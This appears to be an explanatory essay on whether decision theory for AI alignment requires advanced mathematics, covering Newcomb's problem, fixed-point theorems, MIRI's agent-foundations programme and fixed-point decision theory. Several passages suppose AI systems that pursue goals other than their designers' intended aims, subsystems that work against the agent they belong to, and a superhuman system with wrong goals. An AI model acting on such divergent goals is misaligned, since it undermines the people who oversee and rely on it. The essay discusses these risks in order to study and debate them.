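# Does decision theory for AI alignment need advanced mathematics?

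## What is a reflective agent, and which mathematics is in dispute?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the option, then adds up the products. It takes the option with the largest total.

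Most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the phrase "given the option". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. His error is not in dispute, but the main decision theories disagree about cases in which an option is correlated with a good outcome without causing it.

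Some researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) took up decision theory because a program can easily end up in such a case. Somebody can copy the program, read its code, or run it in advance to see what it will do. A reflective agent is one that reasons about itself, its own future reasoning, or other agents that reason about it. Some alignment researchers hold that nobody can understand reflective agents without fixed-point theorems, provability logic (the logic of what a formal system can prove) and related mathematics. Critics answer that the resulting models are too idealised for us to learn anything from them about trained systems.

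Much of the disputed mathematics comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Its researchers gave the name "agent foundations" to the search for precise definitions and theorems about agency, reasoning and choice that alignment work could use.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways to answer it

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes hold.

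| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn of, which here means taking one box. It calculates each act's expected value using probabilities conditional on that act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time, so one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) uses 90% and gets $900,000 against $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

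Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which here is taking both boxes. The choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so the probability q that it contains the million is the same for either choice. Taking only the opaque box therefore has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both adds $1,000 to that, whatever q is.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best results, taking into account everything that computes that procedure or models it accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too. An agent who reasons this way sees only two possibilities, taking one box that probably holds a million or taking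 two boxes that probably hold a thousand in total, so she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares list Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory among the precursors of their theory. Dai's agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation, as if it had not yet observed anything, and it also takes one box.

Since two of these theories agree about the boxes, it takes another case to separate them. Suppose that a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard evidential reckoning she should refrain, because smoking would be terrible news about her arteries. The causal theorist smokes. So does the functional theorist,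 since a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anybody's reasoning. (Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so that the act adds nothing to it. On that account the evidential agent smokes as well, but by the same reasoning she also takes both of Newcomb's boxes.)

Critics of causal decision theory complain that people who follow it end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Its defenders usually answer that the game rewards irrational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can accept that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor arrives, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a game is unfair if it pays people for how they reach a decision, but that Newcomb's predictor pays only for which decision they reach. This reply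 has some force, but it does not settle what the agent should do once the boxes are on the table.

Nothing so far has required more than multiplication. People can state the problem, compute every total in it and argue about the answer, as they have for half a century, without using a single theorem. The harder mathematics comes in because the functional theorist has to ask what would follow if her procedure returned a different answer from the one it will in fact return. She takes for granted that this question makes sense, but it is far from obvious what it means.

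### The circle that ordinary theory leaves out

The version of expected-utility theory that economists mostly use, which goes back to Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, separates states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from acts, which it can. The agent assigns probabilities to the states but not to its acts. This division is sensible for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the rain does not depend on what she expects herself to do.

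The division no longer holds when there is a predictor, because what the agent expects itself to do is then evidence about the state of the world, which in turn bears on what it should do. Huttegger, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, describes this as a feedback loop. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each act and uses those probabilities as evidence about the states. The new state probabilities change the expected utility of the acts. From this the agent learns more about which act it will choose, so it revises its initial act probabilities and repeats the process.

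In Newcomb's problem, an agent using causal decision theory can ignore the loop between its intention and its beliefs about the prediction, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the predictor did. It can't ignore the loop in a variant with two closed boxes, where the agent may take only one and the predictor has put a million dollars in whichever box she expected it to leave. If the agent leans towards the left box, it should think the money is probably in the right one. It then leans right, and should think the money is probably in the left one. Noticing a firm intention to take either box gives the agent a reason to switch, so the only stable state is an even split between the two.

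Decision theorists knew about this long before anyone applied it to AI. Richard Jeffrey, who founded evidential decision theory, added a requirement he called ratifiability. Roughly, a choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is certain of having made it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for a single agent. The logician Eric Pacuit puts Skyrms's version more bluntly in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, saying that, leaving aside the effort of thinking, a decision maker can decide only on an act that is an equilibrium of the deliberation. He adds that people usually neglect the requirement because they usually neglect the feedback.

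Isaac Levi denied that the loop exists. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent that is still deciding has no degrees of belief about what it will do. James Joyce thought that it does have them. He granted that a bet on one's own act may change the act, much as a thermometer can warm the liquid it measures, but he took this to be a problem with measuring the probability. If Levi is right, much of the mathematics has no subject matter, at least for a lone agent. But his view is hard to apply to software, because a program that predicts programs may well encounter its own source code and can then work out its own behaviour.

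A program that works out its own behaviour completely is no better off. Evidential decision theory needs the probability of a state S given an act A, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it will not do A, this becomes zero divided by zero, and the agent cannot work out what A would have been worth. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, point this out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and trace the difficulty to a picture of agency that most theories share. They illustrate it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, and he can hold the whole game in his head without ever having to think about himself. To him the game is a function from button presses to scores, and choosing well means finding the input with the highest score. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that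 world, so she cannot hold all of it in her head, and it may contain copies of her. Her own act is one more fact about the world, and she is not given a function that takes her choice as an input.

Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she models and acts on. If that world also contains agents who are modelling her, she faces a circular problem. To decide what to do, she needs to know what they will do, which depends on what they expect her to do. Game theorists have ways of solving such problems, but they start from a list of players that is fixed in advance and kept separate from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) object that in the real world players are no more special than "rocks or clouds". They wanted an agent that finds other agents in its surroundings the same way it finds everything else.

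### Fixed points, in three families

All these circular dependencies have the same form. If x is what somebody expects, and f(x) is what will happen if they expect it, then the expectation is correct when f(x) = x. A fixed point of a function is a number, or any other object, that the function returns unchanged.

Suppose a radio station forecasts the share x of drivers who will take the bridge instead of the tunnel, and the drivers are listening. If the station forecasts an empty bridge, everyone takes it. If it forecasts that everyone will take the bridge, half of them switch to the tunnel. In general, the share who take the bridge is f(x) = 1 − x/2. A forecast of 50% leads 75% of drivers to take the bridge, and a forecast of 75% leads 62.5% to take it. Only a forecast of two thirds comes true. The same equation would describe an agent that becomes less inclined to do something the more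 it expects to do it.

Mathematicians have many theorems about when fixed points exist. In *Fixed Point Discussion*, Garrabrant (2018) sorts them into three families, which he calls iterative, topological and diagonal.

The drivers belong to the iterative family. If we start with a forecast of 0 and keep feeding the result back in, we get 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875, 0.65625 and so on, halving the distance to 2/3 at each step. Banach's theorem generalizes this to any contraction, a function that brings every pair of points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Formally, there is a single positive ε such that the distance from f(x) to f(y) is at most (1 − ε) times the distance from x to y, for every x and y. The theorem says that a contraction of a complete space (one with no missing points for a sequence to close in on) has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the function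 repeatedly leads there from any start. Engineers meet the theorem in ordinary machine learning, where it helps to show that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train a neural network, converges quickly on a certain well-behaved class of problems, though the loss surface of a large network is not in that class.

Garrabrant includes in the same family a second group of theorems, centered on a result by Alfred Tarski. If f never reverses order, meaning that a larger x never gives a smaller f(x), then it has a fixed point on the interval from 0 to 1, even if its graph is full of jumps. The drivers' response does reverse order, so Tarski's theorem doesn't apply to the radio station example.

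The drivers might instead respond in a more complicated way, about which we know only that small changes in the forecast cause small changes in the traffic. Applying f repeatedly may then no longer converge, but a correct forecast still exists, and a graph is enough to show it. If we plot f on a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, the curve runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break. The result equals the forecast on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on or above this diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

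Brouwer's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Any continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point. In ordinary space, "compact" means that the set is bounded and includes its edge, and "convex" means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Without these conditions, there may be no fixed point. Moving every point of an endless line one step to the right leaves no point in place, and neither does turning a circle through a few degrees.

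Because Brouwer's theorem is so general, we learn very little from it about the fixed point. Suppose the forecast is about a fashion instead of a bridge, people do what they expect others to do, and f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 all come true, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. Garrabrant regards this as a drawback of every application of the topological theorems, since the fixed points may be many, hard to compute and rather arbitrary. A commenter on his post adds that there is a computable continuous function from the unit square to itself with no computable fixed point. The function has fixed points, but no program can calculate the coordinates of any of them to any desired precision.

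Choosers often break the continuity condition, because a small change in expectations can tip them from one act to another. Suppose every driver takes the bridge if the forecast is below one half and the tunnel otherwise. The curve then jumps over the diagonal, and no forecast is correct. Kakutani's theorem handles such cases by letting f return a set of results. At a forecast of exactly one half the two roads are equally good, so any split of the drivers is a reasonable response, and we let f(1/2) be the whole range from 0 to 1. One half lies in that range, so it counts as a fixed point. In general, the theorem requires a non-empty, compact, convex set of points in ordinary space of any finite dimension, and a map that assigns to each point a non-empty convex set of responses. The map must also have a closed graph, meaning that it has no gaps at the limits. Some point then lies within its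 own set of responses. John Nash used the theorem to show that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, possibly random ones, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The convexity condition holds because a random mixture of two best responses is also a best response.

Diagonal theorems use a different method, which needs no notion of distance or continuity. If x is a program that takes the text of a program as input, we can write x(x) for what x returns when run on its own text. For any program f, we can then define a new program g(x) = f(x(x)). Running g on its own text gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so if g returns a value there, f leaves that value unchanged.

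This causes trouble because some functions have no fixed point. *Fixed Points and Diagonal Arguments* (Milewski, 2019) starts with the simplest, negation, which turns True into False and False into True. If f is negation, g(g) would have to equal its own opposite. Neither True nor False satisfies this, so the program runs forever without returning a value. Now suppose we had a perfect predictor of programs, which always stops and correctly reports whether a program x, run on its own text, returns True, returns False or never stops. We could write a program that runs the predictor on its input, returns False if the report is "True", and returns True after any other report. When we run this program on itself, any report the predictor gives is wrong, so no such predictor can exist. This is a slight variant of Turing's halting problem. The same construction underlies Gödel's incompleteness theorem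 and Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can establish the reliability of its own proofs. A theorem by William Lawvere covers all of these cases.

The topological family offers a way to avoid the contradiction that the diagonal family produces. If the predictor answers with a probability p instead of True or False, negation becomes the function 1 − p, which is continuous and has a fixed point at one half. Fallenstein and colleagues use this approach in their oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some of the questions at random.

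Garrabrant's list of uses at MIRI follows the same division. Researchers there used Kakutani's theorem to construct reflective oracles, and Brouwer's to construct logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The diagonal trick appears when an agent tries to trust its own proofs, and when programs that can read one another's code try to cooperate.

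### How advanced is it, and what is it needed for?

Most of this is not very advanced by the standards of a mathematics degree. Garrabrant also put together *Fixed Points* (2018), a sequence of posts with about thirty exercises and some examples of research that uses the theorems. In the introduction, he gives two answers to people who ask him what mathematics to learn for agent foundations. The first is that the introductory class in every subfield has helped him, and later classes much less. The second is to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. He thinks the two answers are nearly the same, because the theorems are spread across algebra, analysis, topology, logic and combinatorics. He says the exercises go little deeper than a first course in each subject.

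So if "advanced" means years of graduate study, the answer is no, at least for the core theorems. The research papers are harder than the exercises, but mainly because they use standard results in unusual ways. A more useful definition of "advanced" is anything beyond the weighted averages we used for Newcomb's problem. An economist who has never had to ask whether an agent's model of itself is consistent can do a great deal with weighted averages, and the dispute is over whether someone who studies AI systems can do the same.

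"Need" has at least three senses here. We may need mathematics to state a problem precisely, to prove that a solution exists, or to build a real system or predict what it will do. These tasks can require very different mathematics, as Nash equilibrium shows. We can state the idea in one sentence, without topology. Proving that every finite game has an equilibrium requires a fixed-point theorem or a substitute for one, though school algebra is enough to find an equilibrium in a particular game with two players and two moves each. The existence theorem isn't enough to predict what two actual people will do, because a game may have several equilibria, they can be very hard to compute, and the theorem doesn't explain how anyone would arrive at one.

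The radio station example illustrates the same point. The station could get close to two thirds in a week or so without Banach's theorem, by announcing a number each morning, counting the cars, and adjusting the next forecast. The theorem explains why this method works and when it would fail. It would be more useful to a station that had to get the forecast right on the first morning.

Emmy's difficulty is different, and in one respect worse, because it arises in stating the problem. There is no generally accepted definition of what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise, in a world where her choice is already a fact, and a proof that some equilibrium exists does not supply one. MIRI's researchers thought that alignment had to begin with such gaps. They reasoned that people can hardly make a system reliable if they cannot say what it is supposed to do. That is a claim about how the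 first sense of "need" bears on the third, and it requires its own argument, since engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could define them.

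## Why did some researchers think the mathematics had to come first?

MIRI published its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. The forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes the agenda's introduction, which makes the fairly modest claim that theoretical work done today will make it easier to design aligned smarter-than-human systems later. By 2018, some of MIRI's researchers were making much stronger claims. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, quote Demski as writing in 2018 that AI safety work seems "fairly hopeless" while people are still so confused about agency and rationality.

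MIRI's term for clearing up confusion was "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defines it roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity, where it can be confusing how 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides. Soares was confused about this at ten, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out.

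The modern answer starts by defining two collections as the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. If we put eight extra objects in front of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the eight objects with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Everything has a partner, so the collection is no bigger than before. Subtraction has no single answer, because taking one infinite collection from another may leave nothing, eight things or infinitely many. This answers both questions without a theorem. Showing that some infinite collections are bigger than others is harder, and Cantor used a diagonal argument to do it. So even in Soares's own example, a careful definition removes some of the confusion and a theorem removes the rest.

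### The argument in five premises

MIRI's researchers did not set out their case as a numbered list, but it comes to something like this:

1. People can build very powerful AI without understanding how it works.
2. To make such a system pursue the aims they intend, they need more exact concepts than they have now.
3. The concepts they have now break down when an agent is part of the world it reasons about.
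4. Researchers can repair those concepts by working on them directly, and can do it in time.
5. Informal argument and small worked examples are not enough for the repair. It takes machinery such as fixed-point theorems and provability logic.

Most of the published defences argue for the first four. Without the fifth, all that follows is that somebody should think hard about agency.

The claim that people can build powerful AI without understanding it is the easiest to accept. Soares points out that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how it works. It also produced brains whose goals only correlate with leaving descendants, which is why people eat ice cream and use birth control. He fears that training will likewise produce capable systems whose goals differ from the ones their designers trained them for.

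Soares's case for needing more exact concepts is weaker. He says that the more powerful an AI system is, the more precisely its designers have to aim it, and that today's ideas of "optimization" and "aiming" aren't precise enough for that. His evidence is that he would struggle to explain those words without talking nonsense. He gives a good example of the difficulty, which is the idea of reasoning about reality. We don't worry about a chess program taking over the world, partly because it reasons only about a chessboard. But ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about reality while believing that the forest was full of spirits, and he can't say why their muddled picture counts as a representation of the world when the chessboard does not.

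This is a real gap in our understanding, but it doesn't follow that engineers must fill it. Doctors have been putting patients under anaesthetic since the 1840s without an agreed account of consciousness. Soares would presumably reply that anaesthetists could learn from their mistakes one patient at a time, whereas the first superhuman system with the wrong goals may leave us no chance to try again. If so, the premise depends on how many chances we get, which we can't work out from a theorem about agents.

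### What "Embedded Agency" asks for

Demski and Garrabrant make the fullest case that present concepts break down. They contrast Alexei, the player outside his game, with Emmy, the agent inside her world. We have a complete theory of agents like Alexei, called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s. It describes an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. The agent gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It drops the programs that disagree with its observations so far, then takes the action with the highest weighted total of future reward, assuming that it will keep choosing this way.

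Although no computer could run AIXI, Demski and Garrabrant say that it makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. AIXI can't give them that understanding of Emmy because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate. No computer can simulate AIXI, so none of those environments contains AIXI itself.

They divide the missing theory into four areas, which they regard as parts of one problem.

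| Area | Emmy's question | Why the usual theory fails her |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Which act is best? | She has no function from acts to outcomes, and may have to ask what would follow from an act that she can prove she won't take |
| Embedded world-models | How can she model a world bigger than she is? | The true world is not among her hypotheses, so many guarantees about learning lapse |
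| Robust delegation | How can she build a more intelligent successor that keeps to her aims? | She cannot consistently trust a reasoning system more powerful than her own |
| Subsystem alignment | How can she stop her own parts from working against her? | A part that exists only to make money may suggest plans that make money and wreck everything else |

The list is good evidence that the standard theory doesn't cover agents like Emmy, but weaker evidence that fixed-point theorems are the remedy. The trouble with trusting a stronger reasoner comes from Löb's theorem, so nobody could describe it exactly without some logic. The money-making part can be described without it, and anyone who has set a sales target and watched the sales staff chase it at the firm's expense will recognise the problem. Demski and Garrabrant call their paper an informal survey, and it used mostly prose and cartoons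 to persuade many readers that Emmy's situation is confusing.

### Can researchers clear up the confusion in time?

MIRI's researchers studied decision theory to fill gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in 2018, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, that a cluster of confusing issues, including counterfactuals and coordination, represents "holes or anomalies" in our best understanding of what good reasoning is. People outside MIRI often assumed that its researchers wanted to program a decision theory into an AI, but Bensinger wrote that this was not the aim. Academic philosophers may have a different aim. *The End of Decision Theory*, a philosophy manuscript, takes the aim to be describing how an idealised decider does decide, because such idealisations help to explain how real people behave.

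Wei Dai (2019), who devised updateless decision theory, is less hopeful than Bensinger. In *On the Purposes of Decision Theory Research*, he isn't optimistic that people can solve decision theory definitively. He values the work for other reasons, such as understanding how flawed decision procedures could make an AI system fail, and he says he is not ranking it above other research. When a commenter suggests checking that an AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws, Dai replies that nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, and that any definition might itself be flawed. This is a problem for the hope that proofs will make a system safe, because a proof shows that a system meets a definition, and people still have to judge informally whether the definition is right.

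Dai argues that decision theory may be more tractable than most of philosophy because a good theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes progress easier to recognize. He adds that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this view. He had also worried for years that this kind of research might speed up the building of powerful AI more than it helped to make it safe. Rice and Manheim report that he gave this as a reason for having stopped working on decision theory.

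The best evidence that researchers can resolve confusions is logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016. Soares acknowledges that machine-learning researchers have no use for it. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory, even an impractical one, of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and now they could. This is a definite success, but only one, and many problems remain open. Soares thinks that some confusions can't be resolved until others have been. *Deconfusion*, a short introduction to the idea, reports that researchers in the field have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but says that the work has not yet succeeded.

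### Chess, steam and rockets

Because there were few results to point to, much of the argument was historical. MIRI's researchers often cited Claude Shannon, whose 1950 paper on computer chess explained how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly. It would list every continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best option. Shannon estimated that there were about 10^120 continuations, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to make its first move. The procedure was useless in practice, but it defined what a perfect move is. Practical programs then approximated it by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reached.

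MIRI concluded that if we can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are confused about the problem itself. It's a good test, and Emmy fails it, since a bigger computer would not help her work out what "if I had chosen otherwise" means. But Shannon's ideal program needed no advanced mathematics, and a child can carry out the same procedure for noughts and crosses. Shannon succeeded by defining the problem well, as Cantor did with "the same size". Chess programmers could then check each approximation to the ideal program by playing games with it.

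The steam engine is the usual counterexample, because engineers built useful engines for over a century without knowing the theoretical limit on their efficiency. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of the ideal engine until 1824. Carnot's result limits how much of its heat any engine can turn into work. In modern notation, the maximum fraction is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%.

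Defenders of deconfusion can accept all of this. Their first premise is that working machines come before theory, and that is what worries them. They can add that an engineer whose boiler burst could build a better one. But they can't easily use the example to show that theory makes machines safe, because Carnot's limit is about efficiency and can't be used to predict whether a boiler will burst. If a theory of ideal reasoning turned out to be like Carnot's, we might learn a lot from it about how capable an AI system can be and very little about what the system will try to do.

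Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which Soares cites, imagines people trying to reach the Moon before they have calculus or Newtonian mechanics. An engineer proposes to point the rocket at the Moon and steer on the way. A mathematician would rather find out how fast to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. She knows that nobody will travel by cannon. Her point is that people who can't answer this easy question have no hope with the hard one. (An earlier essay from MIRI, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, separates this work on the rocket's path from getting off the ground safely and from choosing where to land.)

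Her question has a simple answer. The required speed is the square root of gravity times the Earth's radius, about 7.9 kilometres per second, and real satellites in low orbit travel at nearly that speed. So an idealised model can carry over very well to real cases. But the dialogue's history is invented. Newton published his mechanics in 1687, more than two centuries before anyone built a rocket that could reach orbit, so we have no record of rocket engineers trying to manage without it. The dialogue clearly describes what MIRI's researchers believed about their situation, but it gives us no reason to think they were right. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics would not have been enough, because many other problems in reaching the Moon were at least as difficult as the theory.

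Soares's favourite precedent is James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism. Michael Faraday had discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Maxwell read them and put the content into a few equations, which other people could build on quickly. This is good evidence that formal statements help ideas spread. But Faraday could test his intuitions with coils and magnets and find out when they were wrong. Researchers who study ideal agents have had much less to check their intuitions against, apart from the theorems themselves.

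### Four arguments for the same research

People who defend this research are often defending different things. Rice and Manheim separate four arguments for "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's programme of describing reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. They call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on it. Their example is a precise theory of economics, which would lead from one person's preferences to trade, then to markets, and then to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like a helpful analogy and supports at most one further level.

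| Argument | What the research would provide | Who has made it | Needs a precise theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, with no claim to priority | Dai | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agency, without which alignment is hopeless | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski, Bensinger | No |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned agent from the ground up | Demski, who thinks it possible | Yes |
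| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth | Yes |

Precise specification needs a theory that lets us understand and predict at least one advanced system well enough to be satisfied with it, and we are free to design that system for the purpose. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every advanced system, including neural networks that nobody understands. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. In principle, physicists could calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice they can predict little of interest without statistical mechanics.

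Only the arguments from precise specification and prediction require theorems, because so much would depend on the theory that it must be exact. Yet Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI making the prediction argument, and the argument from deconfusion, which MIRI's staff make most often, could succeed without producing a final theory. Demski even says he doesn't believe there is a true rationality or a true decision theory.

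Several researchers have raised objections to MIRI's programme. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks that its theories will always be too imprecise to support two further levels, and that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a working system to help. Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy, in which case there may be no precise theory to find. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, observed that AIXI is close to what the programme hopes to produce but does not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Richard Ngo objects to the deconfusion argument because work on machine learning also makes people less confused.

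### From "we are confused" to "we need theorems"

None of this yet supports the fifth premise, that informal argument and small examples can't clear up the confusion.

Yudkowsky defends something close to this view. The mathematician in his dialogue complains that nobody can refute a vague proposal, because the person who made it can always answer that his rocket wouldn't do that. Once the proposal is exact, one person can say that the design does Z in a certain situation, another can show that it does W, and the first has to change the design. In a 2016 passage that Rice and Manheim quote, Yudkowsky writes that the main benefit comes from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open". He expects the core of the ideas that people eventually use in a safe AI to fit in about three paragraphs, and he does not expect the complicated parts of the mathematics to carry over.

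This is a strong argument for being exact, but people can be exact without using advanced mathematics. The version of Newcomb's problem with two closed boxes is exact, and simple arithmetic is enough to show that any firm intention undermines itself. If only the simple core of a theory will matter in the end, advanced mathematics is at most a way of finding it, and there may be others. Soares himself describes two. He says that conversations about AI risk in 1998 went round in circles, with people objecting that "we could just unplug it", and that a fourteen-year-old can now avoid this by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which persuades by argument in prose. He also announces that MIRI will work on the same confusions by writing software to test its researchers' intuitions.

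Half a century of informal argument about Newcomb's problem has not produced agreement, although the mathematics hasn't either. A stronger argument for the mathematics is that informal reasoning can give a confident answer that is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and is designed to get as much money as it can. It looks for proofs about what it would receive in each case, and takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five is worth more. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five, though almost anyone would expect it to take the ten, and explaining its choice requires Löb's theorem.

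## Does an agent need a fixed-point theorem to predict its own actions?

The simplest circular problem needs only a belief that affects whether it comes true, without any proofs or other agents. The philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a man called Bob who is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of getting across equals his degree of belief that he will. If he is 30% sure of success, his chance is 30%, and if he is certain of it, he will succeed. Bob can't settle what to believe by looking at the evidence, because any degree of belief he adopts will match his chance of success.

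Bob's belief is self-fulfilling, but a belief can also be self-defeating, as when a forecast that a bridge will be empty sends every driver to it. Either way, an agent predicting its own actions has to account for the prediction's effect on them.

### Choosing what to believe

Abram Demski has described a decision theory for these cases called fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), a name he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Most theories take the agent's probabilities as given and use them to determine what it should do, which would leave Bob stuck with whatever confidence he started with. FixDT instead starts with a map f, where f(p) is the probability an event would have if the agent assigned it probability p. If the agent's opinion makes no difference, as with tomorrow's weather, f(p) is the same for every p.

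The agent then rules out every p where f(p) differs from p, since it could not hold such a belief without expecting it to be wrong. From the remaining fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. In Bob's case, f(p) = p for every p, so he rules out nothing, and since he would rather live, he should be certain that he will get across.

This isn't quite wishful thinking, because FixDT rules out false beliefs even when they would help. Suppose that confidence helps Bob less, and his chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.7p. The only fixed point is now 2/3, so under FixDT he should be two-thirds confident. If he could somehow make himself certain, his chance would rise to 90%, but FixDT rules out certainty because he would still have a 10% chance of dying.

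Demski considers relaxing the rule but doesn't like the result. He imagines a news network whose reports of likely bank runs help to cause them. The network could lower its figures by 10% to calm people, but viewers who noticed would add the 10% back. He also asks why we should still call the figures probabilities if nobody is trying to make them accurate. This is a fair reply for a forecaster with an audience, but it is less convincing for Bob, who has none.

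FixDT also doesn't need a separate list of actions. Suppose we wire a robot's motor to the robot's belief about whether the motor will run. The robot can then turn the motor on just by coming to believe that the motor will run. Predicting an action and choosing it become the same step, so FixDT is a good test of whether an agent needs a fixed-point theorem to predict its own actions.

### When no belief is correct

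FixDT fails if there are no fixed points. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1/2." If the agent gives it a probability of 0.3, the sentence is true, so its probability should be 1. If the agent gives it a probability of 1, the sentence is false, so its probability should be 0. The function from the agent's probability p to the correct probability is f(p) = 1 when p is below 1/2 and f(p) = 0 otherwise, so no p satisfies f(p) = p.

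Demski's remedy is to require f to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. The agent must replace the sudden drop with a steep slope, such as the line f(p) = 25.5 − 50p, which falls from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. Setting f(p) equal to p gives 51p = 25.5, so the agent should assign the sentence a probability of 1/2. Demski's justification is that f represents how the agent forms beliefs, and the agent need not know its own probabilities to infinitely many decimal places. When p is very close to 1/2, the agent can't tell which side it is on.

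We can also keep the drop and use Kakutani's theorem, as we did for the drivers who all switch roads at a forecast of one half. Both repairs give a probability of 1/2, but an agent whose probability is exactly 1/2 makes the sentence false, because 1/2 is not below 1/2. The repairs therefore work only if we assume that the agent can't know its own probability exactly, which is reasonable for a physical machine.

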